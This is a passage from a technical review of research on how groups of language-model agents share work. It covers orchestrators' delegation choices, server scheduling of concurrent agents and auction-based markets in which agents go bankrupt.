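The ten models' average return was about 54 before the promise or the threat, each of which lowered it by between 10% and 15%. The effects varied widely between models. The threat raised Claude Sonnet 4's evenness by 0.23 and lowered its return by 18, while the promise left Gemini 2.5 Pro's evenness unchanged. Under either one, no model divided work as evenly as random assignment or scored as high as the rule that favoured the member with the fewest tasks.

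Shi and colleagues infer that models respond more to concrete consequences than to moral arguments. However, the promise and the threat both began with the order "You must be fair to ensure the welfare of each member", while the two moral appeals contained no order. The order alone might have had the same effect, but the experiment didn't test it by itself.

### Deciding whether to delegate

The mayor had to give every task to someone, but a coding or research agent can also do the work itself. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight newer models decide whether to delegate. The tests, run in October, used 166 office tasks, such as preparing a presentation from research papers. The researchers judged in advance that 89 called for subagents and 77 did not.

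GPT-5.6-Sol started subagents in 93.5% of the tasks that didn't call for them. MiniMax-M3 made the opposite error, working alone in 79.7% of the tasks that did call for them. With subagents available, GPT-5.6-Sol solved fewer tasks than it did as a single agent and cost $4.20 more per task. Kimi K3 was the only model that solved more tasks, took fewer steps and cost less with subagents than without. It worked alone on half of the tasks that called for subagents.

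Caution about delegating may have been sensible, since the researchers' labels reflect where they expected parallel work and separate contexts to help. DeepSeek-V4-Flash delegated almost exactly as planned when the researchers put their ideal plan in its prompt. It succeeded about as often as it did alone and needed about 13% fewer steps on the tasks it solved, but those tasks cost about three times as much. Ding and colleagues also compared individual runs with and without access to subagents. In almost half of the cases where access seemed to help, the main agent never used a subagent, so some of the apparent benefit came from the different prompt or from chance.

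Orchestrators also decide what each subagent may use. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models manage the same fixed set of subagents. The managers could read only text, so they needed subagents for images, video and sound. All but the weakest model matched the type of subagent to the material at least 93% of the time, though text subagents automatically counted as correct. The managers were much less precise when they had to estimate how much file access a subagent would need. Under every manager, subagents opened on average fewer than half of the files they were given access to.

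More expensive orchestrators weren't reliably better. Claude Fable 5 had the highest overall score, 60.0, and cost $92.80 for the full test. GPT-5.5 scored 51.0 for $43.30, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 46.4 for $1.70. None of these newer tests report how evenly the orchestrators divided the work, so they don't show whether current models still divide it less evenly than chance would.

### Judging fairness and practising it

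A model that divides work unequally may still object to an unequal division when asked about one. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared the fairness judgments of language models with those of 150 people. In each scenario, the participant is one of four pirates who have divided ten items of treasure. Some participants judged whether their share was acceptable, and others chose whether to keep it or swap with another pirate. Each model answered the same questions as the people, in the same order.

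The models' answers matched those of the corresponding people between 55% and 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in the main comparison, matched 61% of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4. Agreement was highest when a share was very large or very small, which is also when people agreed most with one another.

When judging how pirates divided treasure, models and people ranked the standards of fairness in the same order, but the models were stricter. Most models accepted envy-free divisions, in which no pirate preferred another's share, more often than people did. They were less willing to accept divisions with weaker guarantees, such as those in which removing one item from another pirate's share would end the envy. People accepted these about half the time, while the most advanced reasoning models almost never did. Whole tasks, like whole items of treasure,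 often can't be divided without some envy, so an agent with such strict standards could reject the best division available.

The models took more than 80% of the swaps that would have left both pirates at least as well off, while people took fewer than half. Most models never accepted a swap that left them worse off and helped another pirate, but a substantial proportion of people did.

Han and colleagues asked about the participant's own share, so their results don't show how the same models would divide things among others. The wording of the question mattered a great deal. Three models whose reasoning the researchers could read usually checked a share against a standard of fairness when asked whether it was acceptable. When asked whether to swap, they reasoned mostly about their own gain, unless the division was envy-free.

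Choosing a member for one task at a time may help explain why the mayor divides work unevenly, because it draws attention to who can do that task rather than to how equal the whole sequence is. An orchestrator that planned all 50 assignments together might divide them more evenly, but Shi and colleagues didn't test this.

Models' choices can also conflict with their stated preferences. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when they saw the records of both and had to rely on one, they tended to choose the algorithm, even if the human had performed better. Smaller models were more prone to this mismatch.

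A similar gap appears when models divide a budget. In *AllocBench*, Wang and Xu (2026) gave models a fixed budget for building reusable tools, where a few widely useful tools were a better use of the budget than many single-use ones. Claude Haiku, Claude Opus, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6 Sol all chose almost optimally when the problem was an abstract exercise in text, but none did when they had to write the tools as working scripts. Wang and Xu then trained a Qwen model on the abstract version. It learned to handle new wordings of that exercise, but its choices about real scripts didn't improve.

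## Sharing processors among agents that run at once

An orchestrator chooses which agents work, but agents that work at the same time must share the processors that run their models. A scheduler on the model server decides whose request runs next. It usually has no information about how good an agent's work is, so the agents that lose out aren't necessarily the lowest-rated. Depending on the scheduling rule, they may be those with the longest jobs, those with the shortest jobs, or those that arrived last.

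### What a model server does with a request

When an agent needs its model, it sends the server a request containing its context. A router passes the request to a worker, a copy of the model running on one or more graphics chips. The request waits in the worker's queue until the worker has room for it. The worker then processes the whole context (the prefill stage) and writes the answer one token at a time (the decoding stage).

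A chip that decoded for one agent at a time would be mostly idle, so workers process many requests together in a batch. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, continuous batching, in which waiting requests replace finished ones after a decoding step. The requests in a batch advance together, so one agent's long context delays every agent's next token. In *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) lengthened every context in batches of 32 requests from 3,840 to 122,880 tokens. Each step then took 2.7 to 3.8 times as long on two of the three models tested. The third model, which compresses its stored context, slowed by only about 10%.

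Memory often limits how many agents fit in a batch. The worker stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to process the context again for every new token. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SAGA*, put the cache's size at about 10.7 GB for one agent with a 32,000-token context and a 70-billion-parameter model. Each of their workers had four 80 GB chips. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes 140 GB of that memory, which leaves 180 GB, enough for at most 16 such agents.

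The cache remains useful while an agent waits for a tool, but it takes up memory that other agents need. In the traces that Guo and colleagues cite, half of all web calls finished within 0.85 seconds and one in a hundred took 45 seconds or more. The server can't predict how long a call will take. If it discards the cache, it has to repeat the prefill when the agent returns. On a test cluster that discarded caches during tool calls, coding agents spent 38% of their time rebuilding them.

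*TripleKV* (2026) compares three alternatives. vLLM, a widely used server program, moves an idle cache to slower memory and fetches it when the agent's next request arrives. TokenCake fetches it shortly before the agent's predicted return, and Continuum leaves the cache on the chip throughout the call.

The longest pauses matter most. A few percent of tool calls, such as software installations and test runs, account for two-thirds of the waiting, according to *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026). A person's approval can take minutes or hours (*Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales*, 2026), and a cache that stays on the chip for that long takes capacity from active agents.

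### Who waits under the simple rules

Many servers, including vLLM, take requests in order of arrival by default. A long request holds up all the short ones behind it. Arrival order also favours the clients that send the most requests over those that *Token Latency Fairness* (2026) calls well-behaved. For this reason, many companies limit each client's requests per minute, but Sheng and colleagues note that such a limit leaves processors idle when few clients are active.

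Running the shortest request first lowers the average wait, but it can starve long requests. If a new 5-second job arrives every 5 seconds, a 60-second job never runs. *MARS* (2026) describes a related problem with memory, in which admitting short work first eventually leaves only workflows with large contexts in the queue. Its scheduler has a separate procedure for clearing them within a memory budget.

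A multi-level queue doesn't need to know how long a request will take. Every request starts in the top queue and moves down a level when it has used up its time there, so short requests usually finish near the top. But an agent's program, meaning everything the agent and its subagents do to finish a task, consists of many requests, and each new one starts at the top again. Luo, Shi and colleagues (2025) show in *Autellix* how this hurts short programs. In their example, two long programs and two short ones share a server that runs two requests at once. The programs wait for a total of 18 time units whether the server uses arrival order or a multi-level queue. With the multi-level queue, the long programs' later requests keep overtaking one of the short programs.

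### Ranking calls by what the program has already used

Autellix, the server that Luo and colleagues built, cuts the total wait in this example to 12 units. It keeps a table of how long each program has run so far. When programs make one call at a time, the program whose earlier calls have the lowest total running time goes first. For a program with parallel calls, Autellix counts only the longest observed chain of dependent calls, because the program can't finish before that chain does. It then sorts the calls into several queues by this figure.

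Long programs could starve under this rule, so Autellix also compares how long a program has waited with how long it has run. It moves a call to the top queue when

(program's waiting time + call's waiting time) / (program's running time + call's running time) ≥ β

If β is 2, Autellix promotes a program that has run for 100 seconds after it has waited 200 seconds, and one that has run for 5 seconds after it has waited 10. If it promoted every call after the same fixed wait, calls from long programs would keep returning to the top and interrupting calls from short ones. A lower β promotes long programs sooner but makes the average program slower.

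At the same latency, Autellix handled 4 to 15 times as many programs as vLLM. Much of the difference came from caching, because this version of vLLM reprocessed a program's growing context at every call. Compared with a version that reused cached context and had other optimisations, Autellix handled up to twice as many programs in three workloads and up to four times as many when the workloads were mixed. Favouring short programs didn't generally harm the slowest ones. In seven of eight comparisons of the slowest 5% or 1%, Autellix had lower latencies than both the optimised vLLM and a multi-level queue.

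### Equal token counts and fair finishing times

An older approach, the Virtual Token Counter, gives every client the same number of tokens. Sheng and colleagues introduced it in 2024, before most servers had to handle large groups of agents. The scheduler keeps a counter for each client, adds to it for every token processed or produced, and gives the next free place to the waiting client with the lowest count. When a client returns after a pause, the scheduler raises its counter to the lowest count among clients already waiting, so clients can't build up credit while idle.

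Sheng and colleagues prove that if two clients always have requests waiting, the service they receive never differs by more than

2 × max(w_in × L, w_out × M)

Here L is the longest permitted input, M is the number of tokens that fit in a batch, and the weights w reflect that output tokens take more processing than input tokens. If 10,000 tokens fit in a batch and an output token counts double, the difference stays within 40,000 weighted tokens, however long the clients compete.

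*Equinox* (2025) points out that a client with many short requests and a client with a few long ones can use the same number of tokens but experience very different delays. Equal sharing can also delay some jobs without making any other job finish sooner. Suppose two jobs each need the whole server for 100 seconds. If they share it equally, both finish after 200 seconds. If they run one after the other, the first finishes after 100 seconds and the second still finishes after 200.

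Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Justitia*, confirmed this with two document-merging jobs. Running the jobs one at a time cut the average completion time from 210 seconds under equal sharing to 166 seconds, and neither job finished later. Their scheduler, Justitia, therefore estimates the order in which jobs would finish under equal sharing and runs them in that order, letting the first job use as much memory as it can. It treats a job with many parallel calls as one unit.

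Justitia measures a job's cost by how much memory it occupies and for how long. A request with p input tokens and d output tokens occupies one more token of memory at every step, which adds up to about

cost = pd + d²/2

A request with 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens scores 1.5 million on the researchers' measure. Doubling the output raises the score to 4 million, or 2.7 times as much, because the request holds more memory for longer. A count that weights output tokens double would rise only from 3,000 to 5,000. When the researchers replaced their measure with this count, jobs took up to 42.3% longer on average.

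To set the order, Justitia keeps a virtual clock V, which records how much service a job present from the start would have received under equal sharing. If the server has memory M and N jobs are active, the clock advances at a rate of M/N. A job that arrives when the clock stands at V and has an estimated cost C gets the finishing time

F = V + C

and the job with the lowest F goes first. Suppose a large job with a cost of 1,000 arrives when the clock is at 0, so its F is 1,000. A small job with a cost of 50 that arrives at 100 has an F of 150 and overtakes it. A small job that arrives at 960 has an F of 1,010 and has to wait. Under a shortest-first rule, the large job would have to let both of them pass, along with every small job after them. Justitia never interrupts a request that is already running, so a job that is next in line may still have to wait for one to end.

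In a test with 300 jobs, Justitia's average completion time was 57.5% lower than the Virtual Token Counter's. About 92% of the jobs finished no later than they would have under that rule, and the worst delay was 26%. Justitia has to predict each job's resource use, which it does with a small neural network trained on 100 earlier runs of the same type of agent. The predictions were off by an average of 53%, but precision did not matter much. When the researchers multiplied or divided the true values by random factors of up to three, the average completion time rose by only 9.5%. A new type of agent has no earlier runs to learn from, so its initial place in the order depends on a much rougher guess.

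### Freeing places that stalled agents hold

An agent can occupy a slot without making progress, a problem that neither Autellix nor Justitia deals with. In *AgentRM*, Jianshu She (2026) looked for such problems in user reports about six agent frameworks. In one OpenClaw case, background tasks filled every slot and held up a user's message for more than six hours. In another, subagents kept their slots for more than 11 minutes after finishing.

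AgentRM manages the slots in an agent program, not the memory of a graphics chip. It has three queues: one for users' messages, one for subagents and one for background work. Tasks that use a lot of time move down, and a periodic boost moves long-running tasks back up so that they don't starve. Every five seconds, a separate process looks for hung turns that have held a slot for more than 30 seconds. It retries them and, if that fails, ends them and frees their slots.

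The evaluation used simulated workloads. The table compares AgentRM with handling turns in arrival order in two of them, a busy system where 10% of 280 turns hang and a faulty one where 30% of 63 turns hang.

| | Busy, arrival order | Busy, AgentRM | Faulty, arrival order | Faulty, AgentRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th-percentile latency | 640 s | 323 s | 563 s | 78 s |
| Turns per minute | 14.6 | 24.5 | 4.1 | 11.0 |
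| Starved turns | 274 | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| Turns delayed over 30 s | 277 | 269 | 61 | 38 |
| Stalled turns not recovered | 29 | 7 | 20 | 5 |

AgentRM counted no starved turns, but almost every turn in the busy system still waited more than 30 seconds. Most of the improvement probably came from freeing slots held by stalled turns. An ordinary priority queue that didn't end stalled turns did no better than arrival order on 95th-percentile latency in any of the five workloads.

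The simulation also made the task easier than it would be in practice by assuming that half of all retries succeed and that AgentRM can recognise a hanging turn. A real system has to infer from silence that a turn is hanging, as Claude Code does, and can be wrong.

### Counting requests or counting tasks

If a server treats every request equally, tasks that make more requests at once get more processing. Suppose four workers serve four tasks. Three tasks have one agent each, and the fourth has the research group with its searchers. The table shows how much processing, measured in workers, each task gets if the server divides its capacity equally among active agents, and how much the group gets if the server divides it equally among tasks.

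| Active searchers | Research group, equal agents | Each other task, equal agents | Research group, equal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.29 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3.20 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

If capacity is shared equally among agents, the group can more than triple its share by starting 12 searchers, which leaves less for other tasks. Sharing equally among tasks prevents this, because more searchers only divide the same share into smaller parts. An orchestrator may still have reason to start a second subagent when the server isn't busy, since one agent can use only one worker at a time.

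Other choices of unit leave other ways to gain. Autellix counts a program's longest chain of calls, so ten subagents that run side by side for 10 seconds each leave their program with the same priority as a single agent that ran for 10 seconds. In Justitia, a user could gain by submitting one large job as several separate ones. SAGA, the scheduler that Guo and colleagues propose, divides capacity among customers in proportion to

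sum over active tasks of (remaining work / time until the deadline)

A customer with three tasks that each need 100 seconds of processing within 200 seconds scores 1.5, and a customer with one such task scores 0.5. The first therefore gets three times as much capacity. This helps tasks meet their deadlines, but it also rewards customers for having more tasks or for setting deadlines earlier than necessary.

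### Slowdown relative to a fair share

Lee and colleagues divide capacity equally among tasks, and measure fairness by how much longer an agent takes than it would alone. An agent's slowdown is

S = (running time on the shared server + waiting time) / running time alone

The time that tools take doesn't count. Unlike a fixed deadline, this measure doesn't penalise an agent for having a long job. But a high slowdown may only mean that the server is busy, so the researchers also take into account how much of the server the agent was due. If G workers serve N active tasks and an agent's task has k active agents, the agent is due a fraction of one worker equal to

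ρ = min(1, (G/N) / k)

If this share stays constant, the normalised slowdown is

U = ρ × time with a request waiting or running / running time alone

When the share varies, the formula adds up ρ over time. A value of 1 means the agent got exactly its fair share, and a higher value means it fell behind.

With four workers and four tasks, each task is due one worker, so each of the research group's four active searchers is due 0.25 of a worker. Suppose D's requests would take 10 seconds alone but are outstanding for 60 seconds, a slowdown of 6. Under equal sharing, D would run at a quarter of full speed and take 40 seconds, so its normalised slowdown is 0.25 × 60 / 10 = 1.5. A single-agent task with the same times would have a normalised slowdown of 6, because it is due a whole worker.

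The score for a whole task is an average over its agents, weighted by how long each would take alone, so it can hide a neglected agent. If agents A, B and C each need 30 seconds alone and have a score of 1, while D needs 10 seconds and has a score of 4, the group's score is only 1.3. The measure therefore protects the group from other tasks better than it protects D from the rest of the group.

A running server can't measure how long an agent would have taken alone, so Lee and colleagues estimated it. They timed individual model steps at different context lengths on an otherwise idle server, then used these timings to estimate the time for every step an agent completes. On 534 recorded sessions, the estimates were off by less than 2% on average and by 4.2% at most. Unlike Justitia and SAGA, this method doesn't need to predict how much work an agent has left.

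### How stored context favours agents already being served

An agent whose cache is still on the chip takes less computation to serve, because the worker can skip most of the prefill. Serving that agent first therefore increases the total work done. But while the agent waits for a tool, its cache can occupy the space another agent needs to start. When the first agent returns, it resumes immediately and refreshes its cache, while the second keeps waiting. A trained orchestrator can give an early favourite a similar advantage by calling it more often, but the advantage from caching ends when the agent's job does.

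Lee and colleagues measured this effect with recorded sessions of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Compared with serving agents in arrival order, keeping caches on the chip reduced the median normalised slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0. But the 99th percentile, which only the worst-off 1% of agents exceed, rose from 6.6 to 10.7. An average would hide much of this, because most agents gained and a few lost heavily.

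In tests on two sets of recorded sessions, Continuum reached 1.5 and 3.5 times the throughput of arrival-order scheduling. But as more agents ran at once, its 99th-percentile slowdown rose from 2.7 to 22.9 in one set and from 3.5 to 25.5 in the other. A given wait increases slowdown most for short jobs, because it is large compared with the time they would take alone.

Limiting how many agents may start doesn't solve the problem. ThunderAgent, a router that admits only as many agents as the available memory can support, reduced interference among the agents it admitted. But its most delayed agents, particularly those with short jobs, spent most of their time waiting to start.

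### Moving delayed agents forward

Duru, the system that Lee and colleagues built, uses normalised slowdown to decide who goes next. A task with subagents has a single score. The system works as follows:

1. A tracker updates each task's score from the time it has waited and the work it has completed. For a new arrival with no completed work, it uses the estimated time for the next five model steps.
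2. The router and the workers take waiting agents in order of score, highest first. If an agent doesn't fit in memory, they skip it for the moment and try the next.
3. If a waiting agent has a score of at least 1 and there is still no room, the router admits it anyway. To bring memory use back within the limit, the router pauses agents that are waiting for tools, starting with those that need the least memory.
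4. If the 99th percentile of ordinary slowdown reaches a target, set at 5 in the tests, the system adds a worker.

Lee and colleagues tested Duru without the fourth step in 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware, with about 1.3 times as much cached context as the chips could hold. They compared it with ThunderAgent, with its workers handling requests in arrival order. Duru was fairer, lowering the 99th-percentile normalised slowdown by 44.4% on average (a geometric mean). Its throughput ranged from 8.2% below ThunderAgent's to 27.4% above it.

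Fairness improved in 14 of the 15 combinations, by 13.8% to 79.5%. It worsened for a Qwen model on Nvidia H100 chips with the Copilot sessions. These sessions add a lot of new input between answers, so agents decoded alongside other agents' long prefills. Reordering the queue can't remove that interference.

The threshold in the third step is also a compromise. Delayed agents stay outside if it is too high, but if it is too low, agents push one another's caches off the chip so often that recomputation slows all agents down, including those the rule should help. A threshold of 1 worked well across the workloads tested.

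Duru doesn't guarantee any agent a minimum share, and such guarantees can fail if they leave no capacity to spare. *Adaptive GPU Resource Allocation for Multi-Agent Collaborative Reasoning in Serverless Environments* (Zhang, Guo and Tan, 2025) describes a small simulation in which the minimums of four agents added up to the entire chip. Whenever the algorithm gave one agent more than its minimum, it had to cut others below theirs, and average latency was no better than with an equal split.

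Adding processors helps when the whole server is overloaded. In a simulated replay of 48 hours of Copilot sessions, Duru completed 97.4% of tasks within five times their standalone time, using an average of 76 chips. Nvidia's Dynamo router, with the same rule for adding chips, completed 93.4% within that limit, using an average of 89. But in simulations of 8 to 256 chips, fairness could get worse as the system grew, even with the same number of agents per chip. Agents tended to stay with the worker that held their cache, so some workers remained overloaded while others had spare capacity.

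## Bidding, reputation and removal

A group can divide work and remove members without a central estimate of each member's value. Its members bid for tasks or resources, earn money from results and pay for what they use. A member that runs out of money can no longer bid, so it drops out.

### Early computational markets

In the contract net protocol, an older method of assigning tasks, an agent with a task invites proposals from other agents and picks one. *COALESCE* (2025), a design for outsourcing tasks among language-model agents, notes that the protocol handles failed tasks simplistically. It also notes that language models' skills are often hard to quantify and their results vary by chance, which can make proposals harder to evaluate and contracts harder to fulfil.

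*Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) proposed auctioning each slice of processor time and charging programs rent for storage. A program would earn fees from the programs that used it, and the storage owner would evict it if it couldn't pay the rent.

Drexler and Miller saw that simple sealed bids could starve a program. If the price stays above its bid, the program never runs, and it has to run in order to raise its bid. Their remedy was to let bids rise automatically:

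current bid = first bid + rate of increase × waiting time

A program whose bid starts at 2 and rises by 1 per second overtakes a steady price of 10 after eight seconds. The rule protects only programs that have enough money to pay their bids.

Their companion paper, *Markets and Computation*, argues that no central program can know all the trade-offs in a large system, because that knowledge is spread among thousands of programmers. It also notes that every trade has overhead, so small programs would do better to join "firms" that use central direction internally and trade only with outsiders.

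In the 1990s, Eric Baum built an economy of simple rules that competed, accumulated wealth and went broke. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it with language models in *Economy of Minds*. At each step, the highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. This scheme, which John Holland described in 1985 as the bucket brigade, assigns credit without a judge by rewarding an agent for leaving the task in a state that others will pay to take over.

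### One round with three bidders

The simplest market works the other way round: agents quote a price for doing a task, and the lowest price wins. Suppose the group pays only for success and charges a penalty for failure. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, give the price at which an agent breaks even:

break-even price = (cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p

Here p is the agent's chance of success. The table applies the formula to three invented agents, with prices in credits.

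| Agent | Cost of an attempt | Chance of success | Price without a penalty | Price with a penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8 | 90% | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| Middle | 4 | 60% | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Cheap | 1.5 | 30% | 5.0 | 16.7 |

The penalty makes the strong agent win instead of the cheap one, which fails seven times in ten. In a second-price auction, the strong agent receives the second-lowest price, 10, if it succeeds. Its own bid doesn't affect its pay, so it gains nothing by quoting more or less than its break-even price.

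The strong agent gains 2 credits when it succeeds and loses 13 when it fails, for an average profit of 0.5 credits per task. If it starts with 12 credits, it has a 10% chance of going bankrupt on its first task. The other two agents earn nothing. If the group also charges each agent a rent of 1 credit per round, the middle agent runs out of its 12 credits after 12 rounds, even though its price was only 0.6 above the winner's.

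Suppose the cheap agent wrongly believes that it succeeds 80% of the time. It bids 3.1, wins, and is owed 9.4 for each success. At its true success rate, it loses about 2.2 credits per task, so it will probably go bankrupt within a few tasks. Until then, it keeps the work from two better agents.

### Agents that misjudge themselves

Fradkin and Krishnan tested whether real models can estimate their own chances of success. Six models predicted their success and token use on 93 software tasks. Each solved 75% to 81% of the tasks, but their average predicted success rates ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview predicted it would use about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000.

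The researchers then simulated auctions in which a model won a task if its break-even price was below a random limit of up to $1. The penalty for failure was $2. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although both had solved 80.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 had predicted that it would solve only 63%. At that predicted rate, the penalty alone puts the break-even price at $1.17, above the $1 maximum. At its actual success rate, the penalty would have put the price at $0.48. An agent that underestimates itself can therefore lose nearly all its auctions even if no one else underrates it.

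Gemini was overconfident but still capable enough to make the largest profit of the six models. Its overconfidence may have hurt the group in another experiment, in which the six competed for 50 tasks. The models solved 29 tasks in one run of the market and 23 in a repeat, and Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the drop mainly to Gemini's aggressive bids. The models solved 27 when a central router assigned the tasks, and 28 in a market where bidders saw their own past records. Two runs of the same market differed by six tasks, so these results don't show which method is better.

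Other systems use more than the agents' own estimates. *Agora* (2026) calculates each bid from a calibrated confidence score and the agent's price and speed. This takes one extra query per eligible task-agent pair, or 200 queries for 10 tasks and 20 agents. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), each agent submits a plan as its bid, and a jury of all the agents, including the plan's author, estimates the plan's value.

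### Buying and reselling a task

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, extended the bucket brigade to agents that learn what to bid. An agent buys a task in its current state, works on it and sells the result to the next agent. The last agent collects the customer's payment. Each agent's profit is

profit = resale price or final payment − purchase price − cost of the work

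The language models stay frozen. Each agent has a small neural network that estimates what the task is worth to it and how far below that value it can bid and still win.

The researchers first tested the market on simulated translation. Translating directly from French to English cost $0.50, while going through Spanish cost $0.02. A finished task paid $1. The market collapsed when each translation step had only one agent.

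Suppose an agent is selling a Spanish text that only one other agent can translate into English. That buyer has no competition, so it can bid almost nothing. The seller can't recover the cent it spent on its own translation and eventually goes bankrupt. The agent that sold it the text then has one buyer fewer, and the failure spreads back along the chain.

Gemp and colleagues found this problem both when buyers paid their own bid and when they paid the second-highest bid. A third payment rule charged the buyer the second-highest bid but paid the seller the highest. It kept value flowing only because the platform covered the difference, which reached $0.88 at one step.

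Adding competitors with slightly different costs restored the cheapest route. Two of the four bidding methods still did poorly with two agents per step, but all four worked with four agents per step. An agent that looks redundant can therefore be useful in a market, because even if it never wins, its bids force the winner to pay more to the agents that did the earlier work. But if an agent that never wins has to pay rent, it will go bankrupt unless someone pays it to stay.

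The market also worked on more realistic tasks. In one, agents with access to encyclopedia, medical, social media or news documents competed to supply evidence for an answer. Two agents with different search strategies shared each collection, and a sales agent wrote the answer. The table compares the market, whose agents all used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with single agents that directed their own searches.

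| Method | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 48.4% | 0.035 cents |
| Single agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 1.060 cents |
| Market, bids adjusted after each win or loss | 73.4% | 0.102 cents |
| Market, bids trained by standard reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 0.053 cents |

The standard bidding method compares each profit with the agent's recent average. As competition grows and margins shrink, even a winning bid can earn less than that average, so agents learn to bid too low. The better method lowers an agent's bid a little after a win and raises it after a loss.

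The market wasn't fully decentralised, because a central language model scored each agent's relevance before the bidding. This scoring accounted for almost half of the market's cost. On another set of questions, which required combining facts from two paragraphs, the scoring cost about 17 times as much as the agents. The market answered 85.0% of those questions correctly, compared with 84.8% for the single Flash-Lite agent, but cost eight times as much in total.

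Agents can also use auctions to decide when to stop revising an answer. On competition mathematics problems, agents that proposed to improve a solution bid against one that proposed to submit it. This market solved 74.8% of the problems with an average of 0.28 revisions per problem. An orchestrator that followed written instructions solved 72.6% with an average of 0.24 revisions, and always revising twice solved 71.8%.

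### Reputation and price

Bidders often know more about themselves than the buyer does. Reputation gives the buyer some independent evidence, but a member needs work to earn it. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a freelance market to study how the two interact. In each round, an agent could bid for jobs or give up bidding to train a skill. The platform ranked bids mainly by this score, with some random variation:

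score = reputation^0.6 / (price / budget)^0.4

If an agent with a reputation of 0.8 bids the full budget, a rival with 0.6 has to bid less than 65% of it to score higher. A newcomer starts with the average reputation for that type of job. Under one setting used in the simulations, a newcomer starting at 0.6 would rise to 0.8 after one perfect job or fall to 0.3 after one complete failure. At 0.3, it would have to bid 23% of the budget to match the agent with 0.8.

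Chiu and colleagues ran markets of 100 rounds with eight language models and two fixed bidding rules. Each agent could take up to three of the 16 jobs in a round. The table lists some of the results.

| Agent | Share of the market | Average reputation (out of 5) | Winning price as a share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 3.34 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 2.80 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 3.36 | 73% |
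| Rule: bid on the best-paid jobs | 5.2% | 3.33 | 80% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 2.68 | 86% |

Reputation alone didn't decide who got work. The rule that targeted the best-paid jobs had almost the same reputation as GPT-OSS-120B but a third of its market share, partly because it charged more and partly because it chose jobs badly. The ten market shares have a Gini coefficient of about 0.20, but they are averages over ten runs, so individual markets may have been less equal.

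Concentration was much higher in a separate simulation with agents that chose at random. When all jobs needed the same skill, the Gini coefficient was 0.70. With 64 types of job and a separate reputation for each, it fell to 0.24 because more agents could find a niche. Letting agents take more jobs at once increased concentration because the agents with the best reputations could accept nearly every job they were offered.

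Chiu and colleagues didn't directly test whether early winners keep winning, but one experiment suggests that incumbents have an advantage. When a poorly paid type of job became valuable in round 30, some agents moved into it but returned to their old speciality after losing to the agents already there. Other rules in the simulation limit this advantage. Recent results count more than old ones, and agents that train or lose bids can take a test that updates their reputation. A searcher like D, which has no record because it has never received a task, could earn one that way.

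### Removal by bankruptcy

In Qi and colleagues' economy, every agent has a balance, a fixed bid and a prompt that states when it may act. Agents pay rent between tasks, and the system deletes any agent whose balance falls below zero. New agents are either altered copies of rich agents or amended versions of poor ones. The system sets each new agent's bid slightly above the highest competing bid, so the agent is guaranteed to win its first auction.

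This forced trial gives every newcomer some record, but one trial can mislead. Qi and colleagues prove only that an agent that makes a profit on average has some chance of surviving forever. That chance is at least

1 − e^(−kW)

where W is its starting balance and k depends on how large and how steady its profits are. For the strong bidder in the example above, k is about 0.042. With 12 credits and no rent, it has at least a 39% chance of surviving indefinitely, and with 50 credits at least 88%. A group that gives its members small balances will lose more good ones to bad luck. Bankruptcy can also miss harmful members, since agents that collude may survive as long as they break even together.

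The researchers tested the economy on financial research, with agents that could each use only one tool. The table shows the average scores when they removed one part of the system at a time.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% |
| Without altered copies of successful agents | 33.5% |
| Without amended versions of failed agents | 26.0% |
| Single agent with all the tools | 45.0% |

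On a test of only 20 questions, the auctions added about one correct answer. Replacing agents mattered far more, especially bringing failed agents back with changes. When the researchers added a generalist with all the tools, the number of generalists rose briefly and then fell back to one, while the specialists multiplied. On mathematics, the economy's best run scored 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for a single unrestricted agent, but its runs averaged only 43.9%.

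*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) studied bankruptcy without bidding. Twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different system prompts, solved an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. They started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for every answer. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine but charged agents 1 unit for every token they wrote.

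The researchers removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, they picked one of the five agents with the highest profit per round and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation. In the control condition, they removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. No agent knew the rules, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

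| | Fines for mistakes | Charges for tokens | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents removed per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Original agents with surviving descendants | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
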